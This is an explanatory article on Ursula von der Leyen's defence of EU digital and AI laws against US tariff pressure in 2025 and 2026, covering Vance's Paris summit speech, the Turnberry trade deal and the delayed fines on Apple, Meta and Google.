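# Ursula von der Leyen's defence of EU AI and digital rules against US pressure in 2025

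## The EU's digital laws and the Paris AI summit of February 2025

Ursula von der Leyen, a German politician, has led the European Commission, the EU's executive, since December 2019. In 2025 the new Trump administration attacked the EU's laws on AI, online platforms and personal data as unfair to American companies, and tied its complaints to tariffs. Von der Leyen said the laws were not up for negotiation. Critics in Europe came to doubt her, especially in November 2025, when the Commission proposed amending several of the laws. The dispute took shape in February 2025, with a speech by the US vice president in Paris and a presidential memorandum ten days later.

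### The digital rulebook

Four laws were at the centre of the dispute. The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets out how online platforms must deal with illegal content and with risks to users and society. It applies to companies inside and outside the EU, according to the Council of the EU, and is stricter for platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users. The law professor Steve Peers (2026) writes that these companies must assess the "systemic risks" of their services. The DSA leaves the definition of illegal content to other laws, according to the European Commission's guide to the act. Fines can reach 6% of a company's global annual turnover (European Commission, 2025). A ban is unlikely because Peers describes a very high threshold, in essence a refusal to remove illegal content, and a court must be involved.

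The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is a competition law for the largest platforms. It sets rules of conduct for "gatekeepers", which the European Commission's *Commission designates Booking as a gatekeeper* describes as companies that stand between businesses and their customers and can act as bottlenecks. For example, a gatekeeper may not rank its own services above rivals', and it must let app developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere.

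The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems by the risk they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act implementation timeline* (2025). It bans a few uses, requires testing, documentation and human oversight for high-risk systems such as those used in hiring or policing, and requires the makers of general-purpose models to provide information about how they built them. These rules take effect in stages, and only the bans, which began to apply on 2 February 2025, were in force by the time of the Paris summit, according to the European Parliament's *EU AI Act*.

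Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, a company needs a legal ground, such as consent, to use personal data. People can ask to see, correct or delete the data a company holds on them. The law protects people in the EU wherever the company is based, so a firm in Ohio that sells to customers in Spain has to comply.

None of these laws singles out American companies by name. The DSA and the DMA select their main targets by size, and most of the biggest platforms in Europe are American. The European Commission's *Gatekeepers Portal* lists seven gatekeepers. Five are American (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft), and the others are ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and Booking, a travel site in Amsterdam with an American parent. The first DSA list, drawn up in April 2023, had nineteen services, of which fifteen were American, not counting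 Booking (European Commission, *Digital Services Act*, 2023). Bloomberg's *Vance Warns Europe Against Over-Regulation of Emerging AI* (2025) reported that by February 2025 Apple, Google and Meta had all paid or faced large EU fines, and X and Meta were under investigation for their handling of content. Trump had told the World Economic Forum in Davos in January that such fines were "a form of taxation". The two governments never agreed on whether to judge discrimination by the wording of the thresholds or by which companies exceed them.

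### What a Commission president controls

Von der Leyen sets the Commission's priorities and assigns its portfolios. The Commission has a near-exclusive right to propose EU laws. It directly enforces the DMA, the DSA for the largest platforms, and the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It also negotiates trade deals for all 27 member states, on a mandate from their governments.

The Commission cannot pass or repeal a law. It proposed the AI Act in 2021, and Parliament and the member states then spent three years amending the Act before adopting it. National authorities enforce the GDPR, oversee the smaller platforms under the DSA and will supervise most high-risk AI systems.

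When von der Leyen said that the laws were not negotiable, she was partly stating a legal fact, because she had no power to sign away the DSA in a trade deal. But she could propose to amend it, and her Commission could decide whether to open a case and how large a fine to set. A promise about the text of the laws was easy for her to make. Enforcement and new proposals were harder tests of her commitment, because the Commission had real discretion over both.

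### Vance's argument

The AI Action Summit of 10 and 11 February 2025 was the third in a series that began in Britain in 2023 with a summit on AI safety. French President Emmanuel Macron and Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi co-hosted it at the Grand Palais in Paris. JD Vance, on his first foreign trip as vice president, spoke for about fifteen minutes on the second morning.

He began by saying that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, which had been the subject of the summit series, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He said that leaders at such meetings tended to be too risk-averse and that AI called for the opposite attitude. He announced four aims: to keep American AI the world's "gold standard" and the partner of choice for other countries, to avoid excessive regulation that could kill the industry as it was taking off, to keep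 AI free of ideological bias and censorship, and to make it serve workers.

Vance made two arguments against regulation. He said America would probably attract over half of the roughly $700 billion that the world might spend on AI in 2028 because it had kept an open regulatory environment. He also argued that restrictions protect incumbents, and that when a dominant company asks for safety regulation, politicians should ask whether the public or the company will benefit. He appealed to Europe directly, saying that trust between the partners needed international rules that foster AI rather than strangle it, and that "our European friends, in particular" should look at the technology with optimism.

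Vance then said the administration was troubled by reports that foreign governments were "tightening the screws" on US tech companies with international footprints. "America cannot and will not accept that", he said, warning that it would be a terrible mistake for those countries too. He cited two EU laws as examples. He said the DSA had created massive regulations about taking down content and policing "so-called misinformation", and he distinguished protecting a child from an online predator from preventing adults from seeing an opinion that the government considers misinformation. He said the GDPR had left smaller firms to choose between endless legal costs and the risk of massive fines, and that some had blocked users in the EU instead.

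Vance's censorship charge, as he put it, is the weaker of the two because the DSA contains no list of forbidden opinions and leaves other laws to define illegal content. But it has some basis, since the largest platforms must also assess their effects on elections and public debate, and those assessments can cover lawful posts. Many European businesses share his more familiar complaint about the GDPR, that fixed compliance costs weigh more on a small firm than on Google. That complaint is hard to reconcile with his defence of the large American companies that the DSA mainly affects, given that he warned his audience against incumbents in the same speech.

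Vance did not name the AI Act, an odd omission at an AI summit in Europe, and Duball remarked on it at the time in *Deregulation, competition take center stage at AI Action Summit*. heise online's *AI summit in Paris* reported that he had sharply criticised the Act, but the transcript does not support this. His general remarks on overregulation plainly covered it, and Meta's policy chief, Joel Kaplan, had said a week earlier that the company would not sign the EU's code of practice for advanced models. Vance's specific complaints, however, were about speech and data.

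The United States also declined to sign the summit's declaration, as did Britain. About 60 participants signed, including China. The text called for AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy, and sustainable "for people and the planet", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025). According to heise online, which cited Politico, the Americans objected to the wording on sustainability and inclusion. The refusal therefore had more to do with the administration's view of global AI governance than with the EU's laws.

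### Von der Leyen's speech

Von der Leyen spoke later the same day and argued that Europe had not lost what she called the global race for AI. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025), she argued that the frontier keeps moving and that putting AI to use in industry is a much larger business, one where Europe has data and manufacturing experience that others lack. She described a European brand of AI built on complex industrial applications, cooperation between countries and sectors, and open source.

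Von der Leyen discussed the AI Act in a few sentences, two-thirds of the way through her speech. She said that AI needs people's confidence and has to be safe, and that safety was in the interest of business. The Act's purpose, she said, was to give 450 million people "one single set of safety rules" in place of 27 national ones. But she also said the EU had to make things easier for companies and "cut red tape. And we will." Rosie Birchard, in *How EU wants to change AI, big tech image amid US pressure* (2025), counted a single use of the words "rules" and "regulations". Von der Leyen did not mention the DSA, the DMA or the GDPR.

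Her defence of the AI Act was a market argument. It addressed the complaint about compliance costs only indirectly, on the grounds that a company that wants to sell across Europe is better off with one law than with 27. This assumes that many member states would have written their own AI laws without the Act, which is plausible but which nobody can check. She did not make the case that the Act's supporters usually make, that some uses of AI endanger people's rights and the state should restrain them even at a cost to business. She also promised to cut red tape but did not say which rules would go. Those details came in November, with the Digital Omnibus.

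Von der Leyen spent more of the speech on money. She announced InvestAI, a plan to "mobilise" €200 billion for AI in Europe. A group of investors and companies called the European AI Champions Initiative had pledged €150 billion, and the Commission's initiative would add €50 billion. According to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), a €20 billion fund would pay for four "gigafactories", computing centres with around 100,000 of the latest AI chips each, about four times as many as in the "AI factories" the EU was already setting up. Von der Leyen compared the gigafactories to CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European countries share.

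The Commission's initial money was to come from existing EU programmes such as Horizon Europe and Digital Europe, with the EU budget taking on risk to attract other investors. That is a reasonable way to run a fund, but it fell far short of €50 billion in new public spending, and Birchard found the pledge thin on detail. By comparison, Macron announced €109 billion of private investment for France alone at the same summit, and OpenAI and its partners had promised $500 billion for their Stargate project in the United States.

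### The meeting, and two ways to read her silence

The published text of von der Leyen's speech did not answer Vance. That alone proves little, because it is a prepared text and Vance had finished speaking only that morning. But heise online, reporting that day, also found that she had not addressed his attack. Vance may not have been there to hear a reply. Brussels Signal's *US VP Vance slams EU censorship at Paris AI Summit* (2025) cited a French television journalist who said that he left before she spoke. Macron did publicly defend AI rules when he closed the conference. "We need these rules for artificial intelligence to progress," Bloomberg quoted him as saying, although he too had promised to simplify.

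Von der Leyen and Vance met that afternoon at the American ambassador's residence, together with Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief. David Sanger of the New York Times, who was in the room for the opening remarks, described von der Leyen as "clearly restrained, at least in public" in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of February 11, 2025*. She praised the optimism in Vance's speech and, according to AP's *Vance offers an 'America First' argument on AI deregulation* (2025), said, "I think the same should go for our transatlantic relations." She did not mention what Sanger called the "gaping divide" on strategy. Vance then sent the reporters out so that the two sides could have what he called a "real conversation".

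Only two official summaries describe the rest of their conversation, and they differ. The White House's *Vice President JD Vance Meets With European Commission President* (2025) listed Ukraine and other conflicts, security cooperation, "fair and reciprocal trade" and American energy, but not AI. The Commission's version also covered Ukraine, trade and energy. Interfax's *European Commission president, U.S. vice president discuss Ukraine* (2025) quoted it as adding that von der Leyen had "underlined the EU's commitment to develop AI for the benefit of all" in an open and competitive market. Liboreiro (2025), in *'We care a lot about Europe,' Vance tells von der Leyen*, also reported, from the Commission's side, that they discussed China's trade practices. Vance could have agreed with the Commission's wording on AI. Neither side reported that von der Leyen defended the DSA in the private talks.

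Some observers saw this as alignment with Washington. Francesco Bortoletto wrote in *Von der Leyen's "European way" to artificial intelligence* (2025) that Brussels "appeared to align" with the Americans. He pointed to von der Leyen's tone and also to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, who promised in Paris to apply the AI Act in a "very innovation-friendly" way and complained of too much regulatory overlap. Mark Scott's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025), written for DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital research lab, likewise concluded that EU leaders now put competition ahead of safety. Carla Hustedt of the Mercator Foundation told Birchard she feared the talk against regulation would lead Europe to stop taking the implementation of its laws seriously.

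The other reading is diplomatic. Trump had announced 25% tariffs on steel and aluminium the day before, and Birchard reported that avoiding a trade war was the first priority in Brussels, where some officials privately thought that being kind to big tech might win favour in Washington. The guest list for the meeting fits this reading, since it includes von der Leyen's trade adviser and chief of staff but not Virkkunen, who was at the summit. Tidey (2025) reported that three days later, at the Munich Security Conference, von der Leyen again stressed shared challenges while Vance accused Europe of retreating from its values. She seems to have had a policy that week of speaking softly to Vance in public, whatever the subject.

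The diplomatic reading explains her silence better. The alignment reading is right that the EU was moving towards simpler rules, but probably wrong about the cause. The Commission had already made simplification the theme of its economic programme, the Competitiveness Compass, on 29 January, before Vance spoke in Paris, and European industry had been asking for it. However, von der Leyen's blunt statement on the morning of the summit that unjustified tariffs "will not go unanswered" complicates the diplomatic reading, because it shows that she was willing to confront Washington that day over steel, but not, at that point, over the digital rules.

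### The memorandum of 21 February

Ten days after Paris, Trump turned Vance's warning into policy with a White House memorandum, *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion* (2025), addressed to the Treasury secretary, the commerce secretary, the US trade representative and his senior trade adviser. It accuses foreign governments of exerting "extraterritorial authority" over American companies and taking revenue that belongs to the United States. Its complaints include digital services taxes, regulations that burden American firms more than domestic ones, limits on cross-border data flows, and network usage fees, which large online services pay telecom companies for the traffic they cause.

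Under the operative part, the administration "will act, imposing tariffs" and taking other measures, if a foreign government uses taxes or regulations to impose a fine, penalty, tax or other burden on American companies that is "discriminatory, disproportionate, or designed to transfer significant funds or intellectual property" abroad. A burden has to meet only one of these criteria, so the EU could show that the DMA treats companies of every nationality alike and still fail the test if Washington judged a fine too large.

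Trump did not impose a tariff that day, but he told the trade representative to decide whether to reopen investigations into the digital services taxes of six countries, four of them in the EU (France, Austria, Italy and Spain). Those are national taxes, outside von der Leyen's control. Two other orders were more relevant to her. The three officials were to identify foreign regulatory practices that hurt American companies and recommend a response, and to investigate whether any practice in an EU country or the United Kingdom pushed American companies to undermine free speech or "otherwise moderate content". The memorandum names no EU law, but the practices in the second order match Vance's description of the DSA in Paris. American companies also got a way to report foreign rules that harmed them.

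Parliament and the member states had written the laws, but von der Leyen's Commission decided whether to fine Apple or Meta under the DMA, or X under the DSA, and any fine could now lead to a US tariff.

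## The trade talks and the claim that digital rules were not negotiable

By early April 2025 Trump had put tariffs on European steel, aluminium and cars, and then on most other goods from the EU. On 9 April he paused the last of these for 90 days, but kept a 10% tariff on all goods and the duties on metals and cars. In an interview the Financial Times published the next day, von der Leyen said what she would and would not concede in return for tariff relief.

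### From "untouchable" to "absolutely untouchable"

She called the EU's tech laws "untouchable" and ruled out talks on value-added tax, according to SpaceDaily's *EU head tells FT it could tax US Big Tech* (2025), which carried the AFP news agency's account of the interview. If the talks failed, she said, the EU could "put a levy on the advertising revenues of digital services". She also raised the anti-coercion instrument. This 2023 EU law, which had never been used, allows retaliation, including in services and public contracts, when another country uses trade to force a policy change.

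Von der Leyen therefore also made digital policy part of the trade dispute. She would not bargain over laws already in force, but she was ready to threaten a new tax on companies such as Google and Meta, which would work as a threat only if the EU was willing to drop it. Corlin and Armangau, in *Von der Leyen ready to hit tech and services*, reported that the DSA and DMA would stay out of the talks, though she was open to discussing product standards. Some observers doubted that this would last. Fortune reported that Andrew Kenningham of the consultancy Capital Economics told clients the EU would more likely offer to "ease regulation and reduce taxation of digital services firms" as part of a deal.

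At a press conference on 23 June, von der Leyen was asked more specifically whether the Commission might exempt American companies from the DMA or from the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, a charge on carbon-intensive imports. Agence Europe's *Ursula von der Leyen denies she is prepared to relax application* quoted her reply that some topics touched the "sovereignty of the decision-making process in the European Union", and that this was "absolutely untouchable". The answer sounded firmer than the one in April, when she had put the laws themselves off limits, but it covered less. She was now defending the EU's right to decide on those laws, and the Commission could soften the DMA of its own accord without violating that right.

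The question arose again a week later, after Trump had broken off trade talks with Canada over its planned digital services tax, accusing Ottawa of copying the EU, and Canada had abandoned the tax. Stieffatre reported in *Under pressure from US, European Commission continues to deny any relaxation* that a Commission spokesperson ruled out adjusting the implementation of EU laws to suit other countries. Teresa Ribera, the Commission vice-president responsible for competition, took a slightly softer line. She favoured "having a dialogue" with companies and political forces if regulation caused problems, but would not tolerate other countries "telling us what laws we should have".

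### What "not negotiable" could mean

Von der Leyen and her officials clearly promised that the EU would not change a digital law in exchange for a trade deal. The spokesperson went further on 30 June, promising that the EU would not enforce the laws more gently against American companies. Von der Leyen had at least implied this a week earlier, since she was asked about exemptions. Nobody at the Commission promised to leave the digital laws unchanged whatever the reason, and they could hardly have done so after announcing in January that they would simplify EU rules. But anyone who heard only the word "untouchable" could reasonably have taken it that way.

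The text of a trade deal can show whether the EU gave up a law in exchange for better terms. It is little help in assessing enforcement, which has to be judged from the record of investigations and fines. Later amendments are harder still to judge, because the Commission might weaken a law in the same way whether European companies, Washington or both had asked for it.

Zach Meyers, research director at the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a Brussels think tank, saw an opportunity in this ambiguity. Nine days before the deal, Meyers (2025) argued in *In transatlantic trade talks* that Britain had skilfully presented decisions it had taken for its own reasons as concessions to Trump. The EU could do the same, Meyers wrote, with a "dialogue" on DMA enforcement, the already abandoned plan for an EU-wide digital services tax, and the AI Act's code of practice, which the Commission had softened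 partly to spare European firms paperwork. Meyers opposed any real concession because Britain still faced a 10% tariff after its deal, Trump had threatened Canada with higher tariffs even after it gave up its digital services tax, and nobody knew how long an agreement with him would last.

### Threats and counter-threats

The EU had an annual surplus of almost €200 billion in goods with the United States and a deficit of €109 billion in services, according to Fortune. It therefore had the most to lose from tariffs on goods and could retaliate most effectively against services. It had prepared tariffs on about €21 billion of American goods, including motorcycles and orange juice, but von der Leyen put them on hold on 10 April to give the talks a chance. Retaliation against services would have been harder to agree on because Ireland, where many American multinationals have their European operations,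 was likely to oppose it. Ireland's trade minister called the idea an "extraordinary escalation".

In July Trump threatened a 30% tariff from 1 August. Meyers described European leaders as deeply divided over whether to compromise or retaliate, but united in keeping the digital laws out of any deal. American demands on digital policy were unusually clear. Trump wanted Europe to drop digital services taxes, scrap the DMA, and weaken the DSA and the AI Act.

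### Two accounts of the July deal

Von der Leyen and Trump reached a deal on 27 July at his golf resort in Turnberry, Scotland. The United States would charge tariffs of no more than 15% on most European goods, and the EU would abolish its remaining tariffs on American industrial goods. The two sides had no joint text at first, so each published its own account.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), dated 28 July, states that the two sides "intend to address unjustified digital trade barriers", that the EU confirms it will not "adopt or maintain network usage fees", and that both will keep customs duties on electronic transmissions at zero. The European Commission's *EU-US trade deal explained* (2025), published a day later, mentions neither digital barriers nor network usage fees, and states that the deal "fully respects the EU's regulatory sovereignty". The White House also wrote that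 the EU would keep paying a 50% tariff on steel, while the Commission wrote that quotas would cut that rate.

Reporters asked the Commission about the missing paragraph. According to Heise's *EU-US customs deal*, officials insisted on the Monday that they had not conceded anything on tech regulation and would keep enforcing the DSA, the DMA and the AI Act. On the Tuesday a spokesperson acknowledged that the White House's digital paragraph was accurate, but said it did not affect the EU's rules or its freedom to regulate. The same day the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told CNBC that digital services, taxes and what he saw as an attack on American tech companies would still be up for negotiation. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the AI Act, worried that giving in to pressure would encourage Trump to target European legislation next.

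### Network usage fees

The only specific digital measure the EU gave up was a plan to make online platforms help pay for telecom networks, which had never become law. European telecom companies had long argued for such a payment because American platforms, above all video streaming services, cause much of the traffic on their networks. Advanced Television's *No 'fair share' in EU/US trade deal* (2025) noted opponents' reply that people buy broadband subscriptions because of that content. The Commission had tried several times to introduce the payment, but by 2025 strong opposition had left it little chance of adoption. Industry and consumer groups both approved of the EU's decision to drop it, according to Brussels Signal (2025).

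The EU gave up little with this concession, which many Europeans wanted anyway. But Trump had listed these fees among his complaints in his February memorandum, and the Commission was now telling a foreign government that it would not propose a particular law. Even if no existing law changed, that is hard to reconcile with von der Leyen's statement in June that the EU's decision-making was untouchable.

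The promise may also have covered less than it seemed to. Markeviciute (2025), in *Fragile truce*, pointed out that the Commission was planning a Digital Networks Act with a procedure for settling disputes over interconnection, the arrangements by which networks exchange traffic. If a telecom company could use that procedure to make a platform pay, the platform would in effect be paying the fee.

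### Three weeks of argument over "non-tariff barriers"

Officials had expected to publish a joint text within days of the July announcement. It took until 21 August, partly because the two sides disagreed over the phrase "non-tariff barriers", meaning rules or practices other than customs duties that make trade harder. According to TRT World's *EU resists US pressure on digital law in trade deal talks* (2025), a Reuters account of a Financial Times report, Washington counted the digital rules among these barriers and wanted to keep open the possibility of concessions on the DSA, while the Commission called any relaxation a red line.

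The delay was expensive for Europe. The Commission had expected Trump to cut the tariff on European cars from 27.5% to 15% by 15 August, but a US official signalled that Trump would wait for the joint text. Von der Leyen's negotiators held out over the wording on digital rules while European carmakers still faced the higher rate, which is good evidence that they were serious about their red line.

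### The Joint Statement

The European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework on an agreement* (2025) is not legally binding, and none of its nineteen points mentions the DSA, the DMA or the AI Act. Point 8 commits the two sides to work together "to reduce or eliminate non-tariff barriers" and then covers cars and technical standards. It neither includes nor excludes digital rules, so both sides seem to have settled for less than they wanted.

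Point 17, the digital clause, nearly repeats the White House's July paragraph, but the two sides now "commit to address" unjustified digital trade barriers, where in July they only "intend to". The wording became stronger during the three weeks in which the Commission was resisting this kind of language. Nobody defined "unjustified". The promise on network usage fees comes next, introduced by the words "in that respect". The Commission can argue from those words that the fees were the barrier in question and that it has dealt with them, while Washington can treat the fees as one example and the DSA as the next one to address.

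In point 5, the EU says it intends to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips for its computing centres. This was probably a small concession, since the gigafactories that von der Leyen had announced in Paris would need large numbers of advanced chips anyway. The EU also plans to adopt security rules for technology "in line with those of the United States" to keep chips from reaching "destinations of concern", and the US will try to ease chip exports once those rules are in place. The German Marshall Fund (2025) also noted this added language in its comparison of the deal's terms. The plan would match European rules to American ones in a field close to AI policy, and in that respect it is more specific than anything in point 17. The Commission described it to the public more mildly, as close cooperation to keep chips out of untrustworthy hands.

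Other European laws did worse. In points 10 to 12 the EU names four of them:

- On the Deforestation Regulation, it will work to address the concerns of American producers and exporters.
- On the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, it will work to provide "additional flexibilities".
- On the two corporate sustainability directives, which cover reporting and companies' responsibility for harm in their supply chains, it will make efforts to prevent "undue restrictions on transatlantic trade". For the supply-chain directive this includes a commitment to "propose changes" to the rules on civil liability and climate plans.

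### How well the claim fits the text

The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU-US Joint Statement* begins its answer on what the deal means for the DMA and DSA with "Nothing", and adds that changes to them "were not on the table".

That is a fair account of the text for those two laws, and points 10 to 12 are the best evidence for it. When the negotiators agreed to adjust a European law, they named it and described the adjustment, so the absence of the digital laws is unlikely to be an oversight. American industry read the deal the same way. ACT | The App Association's *Announced U.S* (2025), a statement from a trade group for app developers, welcomed the promise on network usage fees but regretted that the July terms did nothing about the DMA or the AI Act. The group wanted these laws weakened, so it had good reason to mention any concession it found.

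The Commission overstated its case in two ways, however. It wrote that the Joint Statement contains no commitment on digital regulations, but the statement includes a promise never to adopt network usage fees, which neither of the Commission's two public guides to the deal mentions. It also wrote that "our legislative framework and our regulatory autonomy are not up for negotiation", a principle that covers every EU law. This is hard to reconcile with point 12, in which the EU commits itself to proposing changes to a named directive. The Commission called this an exchange of views and pointed out that it had already proposed to simplify the directive before the deal. That is a reasonable defence, and close to the tactic that Meyers had recommended. But the Commission had still been willing to write its own reform plans into an agreement with Washington, which made it easier to suspect a bargain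 whenever it later reformed a digital law.

Critics of the wording argue instead that the deal opened a process in which the Americans could keep pressing their demands. Markeviciute broadly favoured the deal but found it full of vague commitments to discuss things, and thought its value was in allowing time for further talks on digital barriers. Max Bank of the campaign group LobbyControl feared a gradual erosion of EU law if the American interpretation prevailed, Heise reported. Four days after the Joint Statement, Trump threatened new tariffs on countries whose digital rules harm American companies, which lent some support to both views.

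As far as the published text shows, von der Leyen kept the promise not to change a digital law in exchange for the deal. But she did not get Washington to agree that the laws were outside the negotiation. The Joint Statement could have included a sentence saying they were, and without one each government was free to give its own public a different account. She probably could not have got much more, given the threat of a 30% tariff and how little of its retaliation the EU was prepared to use.

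### The deal in 2026

The EU took almost a year to carry out its side of the deal. The Commission proposed the necessary tariff cuts on 28 August 2025, but Parliament's trade committee postponed its vote twice, according to the European Parliament's *Agreement reached to put EU-US trade on a more stable footing*. It did so in January 2026 because of Trump's trade threats against European countries over Greenland, and in February because of a US Supreme Court ruling.

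The court ruled on 20 February, by six votes to three, that the 1977 emergency powers act does not allow a president to impose tariffs. Grieger (2026), in *What to expect after the landmark United States Supreme Court tariff ruling?*, explained that the ruling invalidated the "reciprocal" tariffs of April 2025, but not those on steel or cars, which rest on a different law. Much of the pressure on von der Leyen during the negotiations therefore had no legal basis. She could not have counted on such a ruling in July 2025, and it might not have helped her much, because Trump replaced the lost tariffs within days under a law that allows a general tariff for up to 150 days.

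The European Parliament approved the tariff cuts on 16 June by 440 votes to 151, with conditions listed in its *Adjustment of customs duties and opening of tariff quotas* (2026). The Commission may suspend the cuts if the United States breaks the Joint Statement or undermines its objectives, and they expire at the end of 2029 unless the EU renews them. Member states gave final approval on 25 June, before Trump's 4 July deadline, according to The Straits Times' *EU-US trade deal to take effect before Trump deadline* (2026).

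When the 150-day tariff ran out in July, Washington brought in new duties. The Commission called them "unjustified" but said its priority was keeping the total under 15%, according to Euronews' *EU set to bow to fresh US tariffs after current regime lapses* (2026). In late November the administration proposed another set against 14 trading partners that it accuses of excess industrial capacity. Almazora (2026), in *New Section 301 tariffs target China, EU and 12 other trade partners*, described the proposal as an attempt to rebuild a tariff programme that federal courts had cut down twice that year. The EU would again pay no more than 15%, and a public hearing is due on 25 January, according to The Korea Times' *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (2026). Euronews' *Will the EU stand firm as US tariff tensions escalate?* (2026) reported on 1 December that 50% tariffs on steel were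 also putting the deal under pressure.

The 15% ceiling has thus outlasted the tariffs it was meant to limit, which is more than Meyers expected of any deal with Trump. The digital dispute also continues. Parliament's law covers only customs duties, so point 17 remains a political promise that each side can interpret as it likes. Days before the vote, Trump had threatened France with tariffs over its digital rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *EU Lawmakers Approve US Trade Deal Ahead of Trump Deadline* (2026). In *EU passes Turnberry deal, but the tech fight starts now*, Stan (2026) noted that Washington had explicitly linked further tariff relief to how the EU enforces the DMA and DSA. Trump also still has legal means to impose tariffs. Grieger pointed to an untested section of the Tariff Act of 1930 that allows duties of up to 50% on countries that discriminate against American commerce,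 which Trump accuses the EU of doing through its digital laws.

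## Enforcement against US companies and Washington's response

In early April 2025 von der Leyen called the EU's digital laws untouchable. Later that month she told Politico, "We apply the rules fairly, proportionally, and without bias," as quoted by Siebold in *EU says it will enforce digital rules irrespective of CEO and location*. She pointed to open cases against TikTok, X, Apple and Meta, and said the Commission did not care where a company came from or who ran it.

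Washington said von der Leyen's Commission treated American companies more harshly than others, while critics in Europe came to suspect that it went easy on the American companies for fear of US tariffs.

### The charge of discrimination

Meta was among the first to make Washington's case. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in early 2025 that EU fines were "almost like a tariff", and Joel Kaplan said in Munich that February that the company would raise discriminatory treatment with Trump (Meyer, 2025, *Europe refuses to delay Meta and Apple antitrust decisions*). On 25 August, Trump wrote that digital taxes and laws on digital services and markets were "designed to harm, or discriminate against, American technology" and gave China's largest tech companies "a complete pass" (Butler, *Trump threatens tariffs on nations imposing digital taxes on US tech*). Henna Virkkunen usually replied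 that the rules were the same for American, European and Chinese companies.

Trump was wrong that the EU's digital rules spare Chinese companies. By February 2025 the Commission had opened DSA proceedings against TikTok and AliExpress. The Jacques Delors Centre's *Why the DSA is not up for negotiation* (2025) also lists proceedings against the Chinese shopping site Temu and several European adult-content sites. In May 2026 the Commission fined Temu €200 million under the DSA (Eunews, 2026), €80 million more than it had fined X under the same law.

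However, most enforcement is against American companies. Meyer thought this was most likely because they dominate the European market. This is plausible, but the DMA cases cannot confirm it. Most gatekeepers are American, and both DMA fines of 2025 went to American companies, so there is no European or Chinese company that did the same thing and whose treatment could be compared with theirs.

### Apple and Meta

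The European Commission announced its first two DMA fines on 23 April 2025, €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta (*Commission finds Apple and Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act*, 2025). Apple had restricted app developers from telling customers about cheaper offers outside its App Store and sending them there to buy. Meta had made Facebook and Instagram users choose between letting it combine their personal data for targeted advertising and paying a monthly subscription. The DMA required Meta to also offer an equivalent service that uses less of their data.

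*European Commission fines Apple and Meta for not complying with the DMA* (Munch, 2025) reports that the Meta decision covered only March to November 2024. Meta then introduced another free version, which it said used less data, and the Commission was still assessing it. Both companies had 60 days to comply.

Under the DMA, a fine can reach 10% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, or 20% for repeated violations. Apple's revenue in 2024 was about $391 billion and Meta's about $164 billion, so each company's fine was roughly 0.15% of its revenue. Michigan Public's *The European Union hits Apple and Meta with 700 million euros* (2025) noted that the Commission had imposed much larger fines on tech companies in earlier antitrust cases.

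A small fine is weak evidence of restraint. The maximum is meant for the worst cases, the DMA's obligations had applied for only a year, and Meta's breach lasted eight months. But Margrethe Vestager, Teresa Ribera's predecessor as competition commissioner, had set a precedent for restraint in November 2024 by keeping a €798 million fine on Meta low to avoid angering the newly elected Trump, according to Crofts, Hirst and colleagues (2025), in *EU’s retreat over Google fine sets dangerous precedent for antitrust enforcers*, a commentary for MLex, a news service that covers regulators.

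The timing is more suspicious. Ribera had said in February that the decisions would come in March. Crofts and colleagues wrote that the Commission pulled the fines as its negotiators were arriving in Washington for trade talks, then issued them a couple of weeks later. If that is right, the fines were probably on hold when von der Leyen gave Politico her assurance.

### The August threat and the Google fine

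On 25 August, four days after the Joint Statement, Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs and limits on exports of American chips to countries that did not change their policies. Commission spokeswoman Paula Pinho replied the next day that regulating economic activity on EU territory was "the sovereign right of the EU and its member states", according to Bloomberg's *EU Defends Digital Taxes After Trump Calls Them Unfair on US* (2025).

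Ribera told the Financial Times that the EU's negotiators had been "nice" to Washington, and that the EU should be ready to walk away from the trade deal if Trump acted on his threats. She also promised that the investigations of American companies would continue. The Irish Times reprinted the interview as *Stand up to Trump on Big Tech, says EU antitrust chief*.

The Commission had been investigating Google's advertising technology since 2021. On Friday 29 August it told the company to expect a decision on the Monday, but no announcement came. *Google's adtech fine pulled at last minute over EU-US trade tensions* (Crofts, Vasant and Hirst, 2025) reported that Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, had objected and had the decision suspended on the Monday morning, which the article called "highly irregular". Two days later, Crofts and colleagues reported that von der Leyen's own team had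 made the final decision to shelve it.

The Commission held back its adtech fine against Google while it waited for Washington to make its promised tariff cut for European cars, three people told Reuters (Foo, 2025, *Google adtech fine on hold as EU awaits lower US car duties*). Without the cut, European carmakers stood to pay an extra $500 million for August alone. Bloomberg's *Google’s Adtech Fine Delayed as EU Frets Over Trump Backlash* (2025) also reported that senior Commission figures outside the competition team were worried about the decision's timing and severity.

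The Commission denied that Šefčovič had stopped the fine, saying that the investigation was "still ongoing" and that "no decision has been taken" (Agence Europe, *European Commission denies that Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič has intervened*). Both statements would also be true if the decision had been suspended hours before its adoption. *Šefčovič says ‘procedures exist for a reason’ after blocking EU’s Google fine* (Crofts, 2025) reports that he said he supported Ribera's work but defended the use of internal procedures as "nothing out of the ordinary". The press accounts rest on unnamed sources, but three news organisations reached much the same conclusion, and Šefčovič came close to confirming it. Trade concerns very probably held up the fine, two months after a Commission spokesperson had ruled out adjusting enforcement to suit other countries.

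The US Justice Department's role was less hostile than it first appeared. Gail Slater, the head of its antitrust division, had emailed her counterpart in Brussels over the weekend to suggest a delay, which Ribera's staff had refused. According to Crofts and colleagues, Slater wanted to align the timing with her own case against Google and keep antitrust out of the trade talks.

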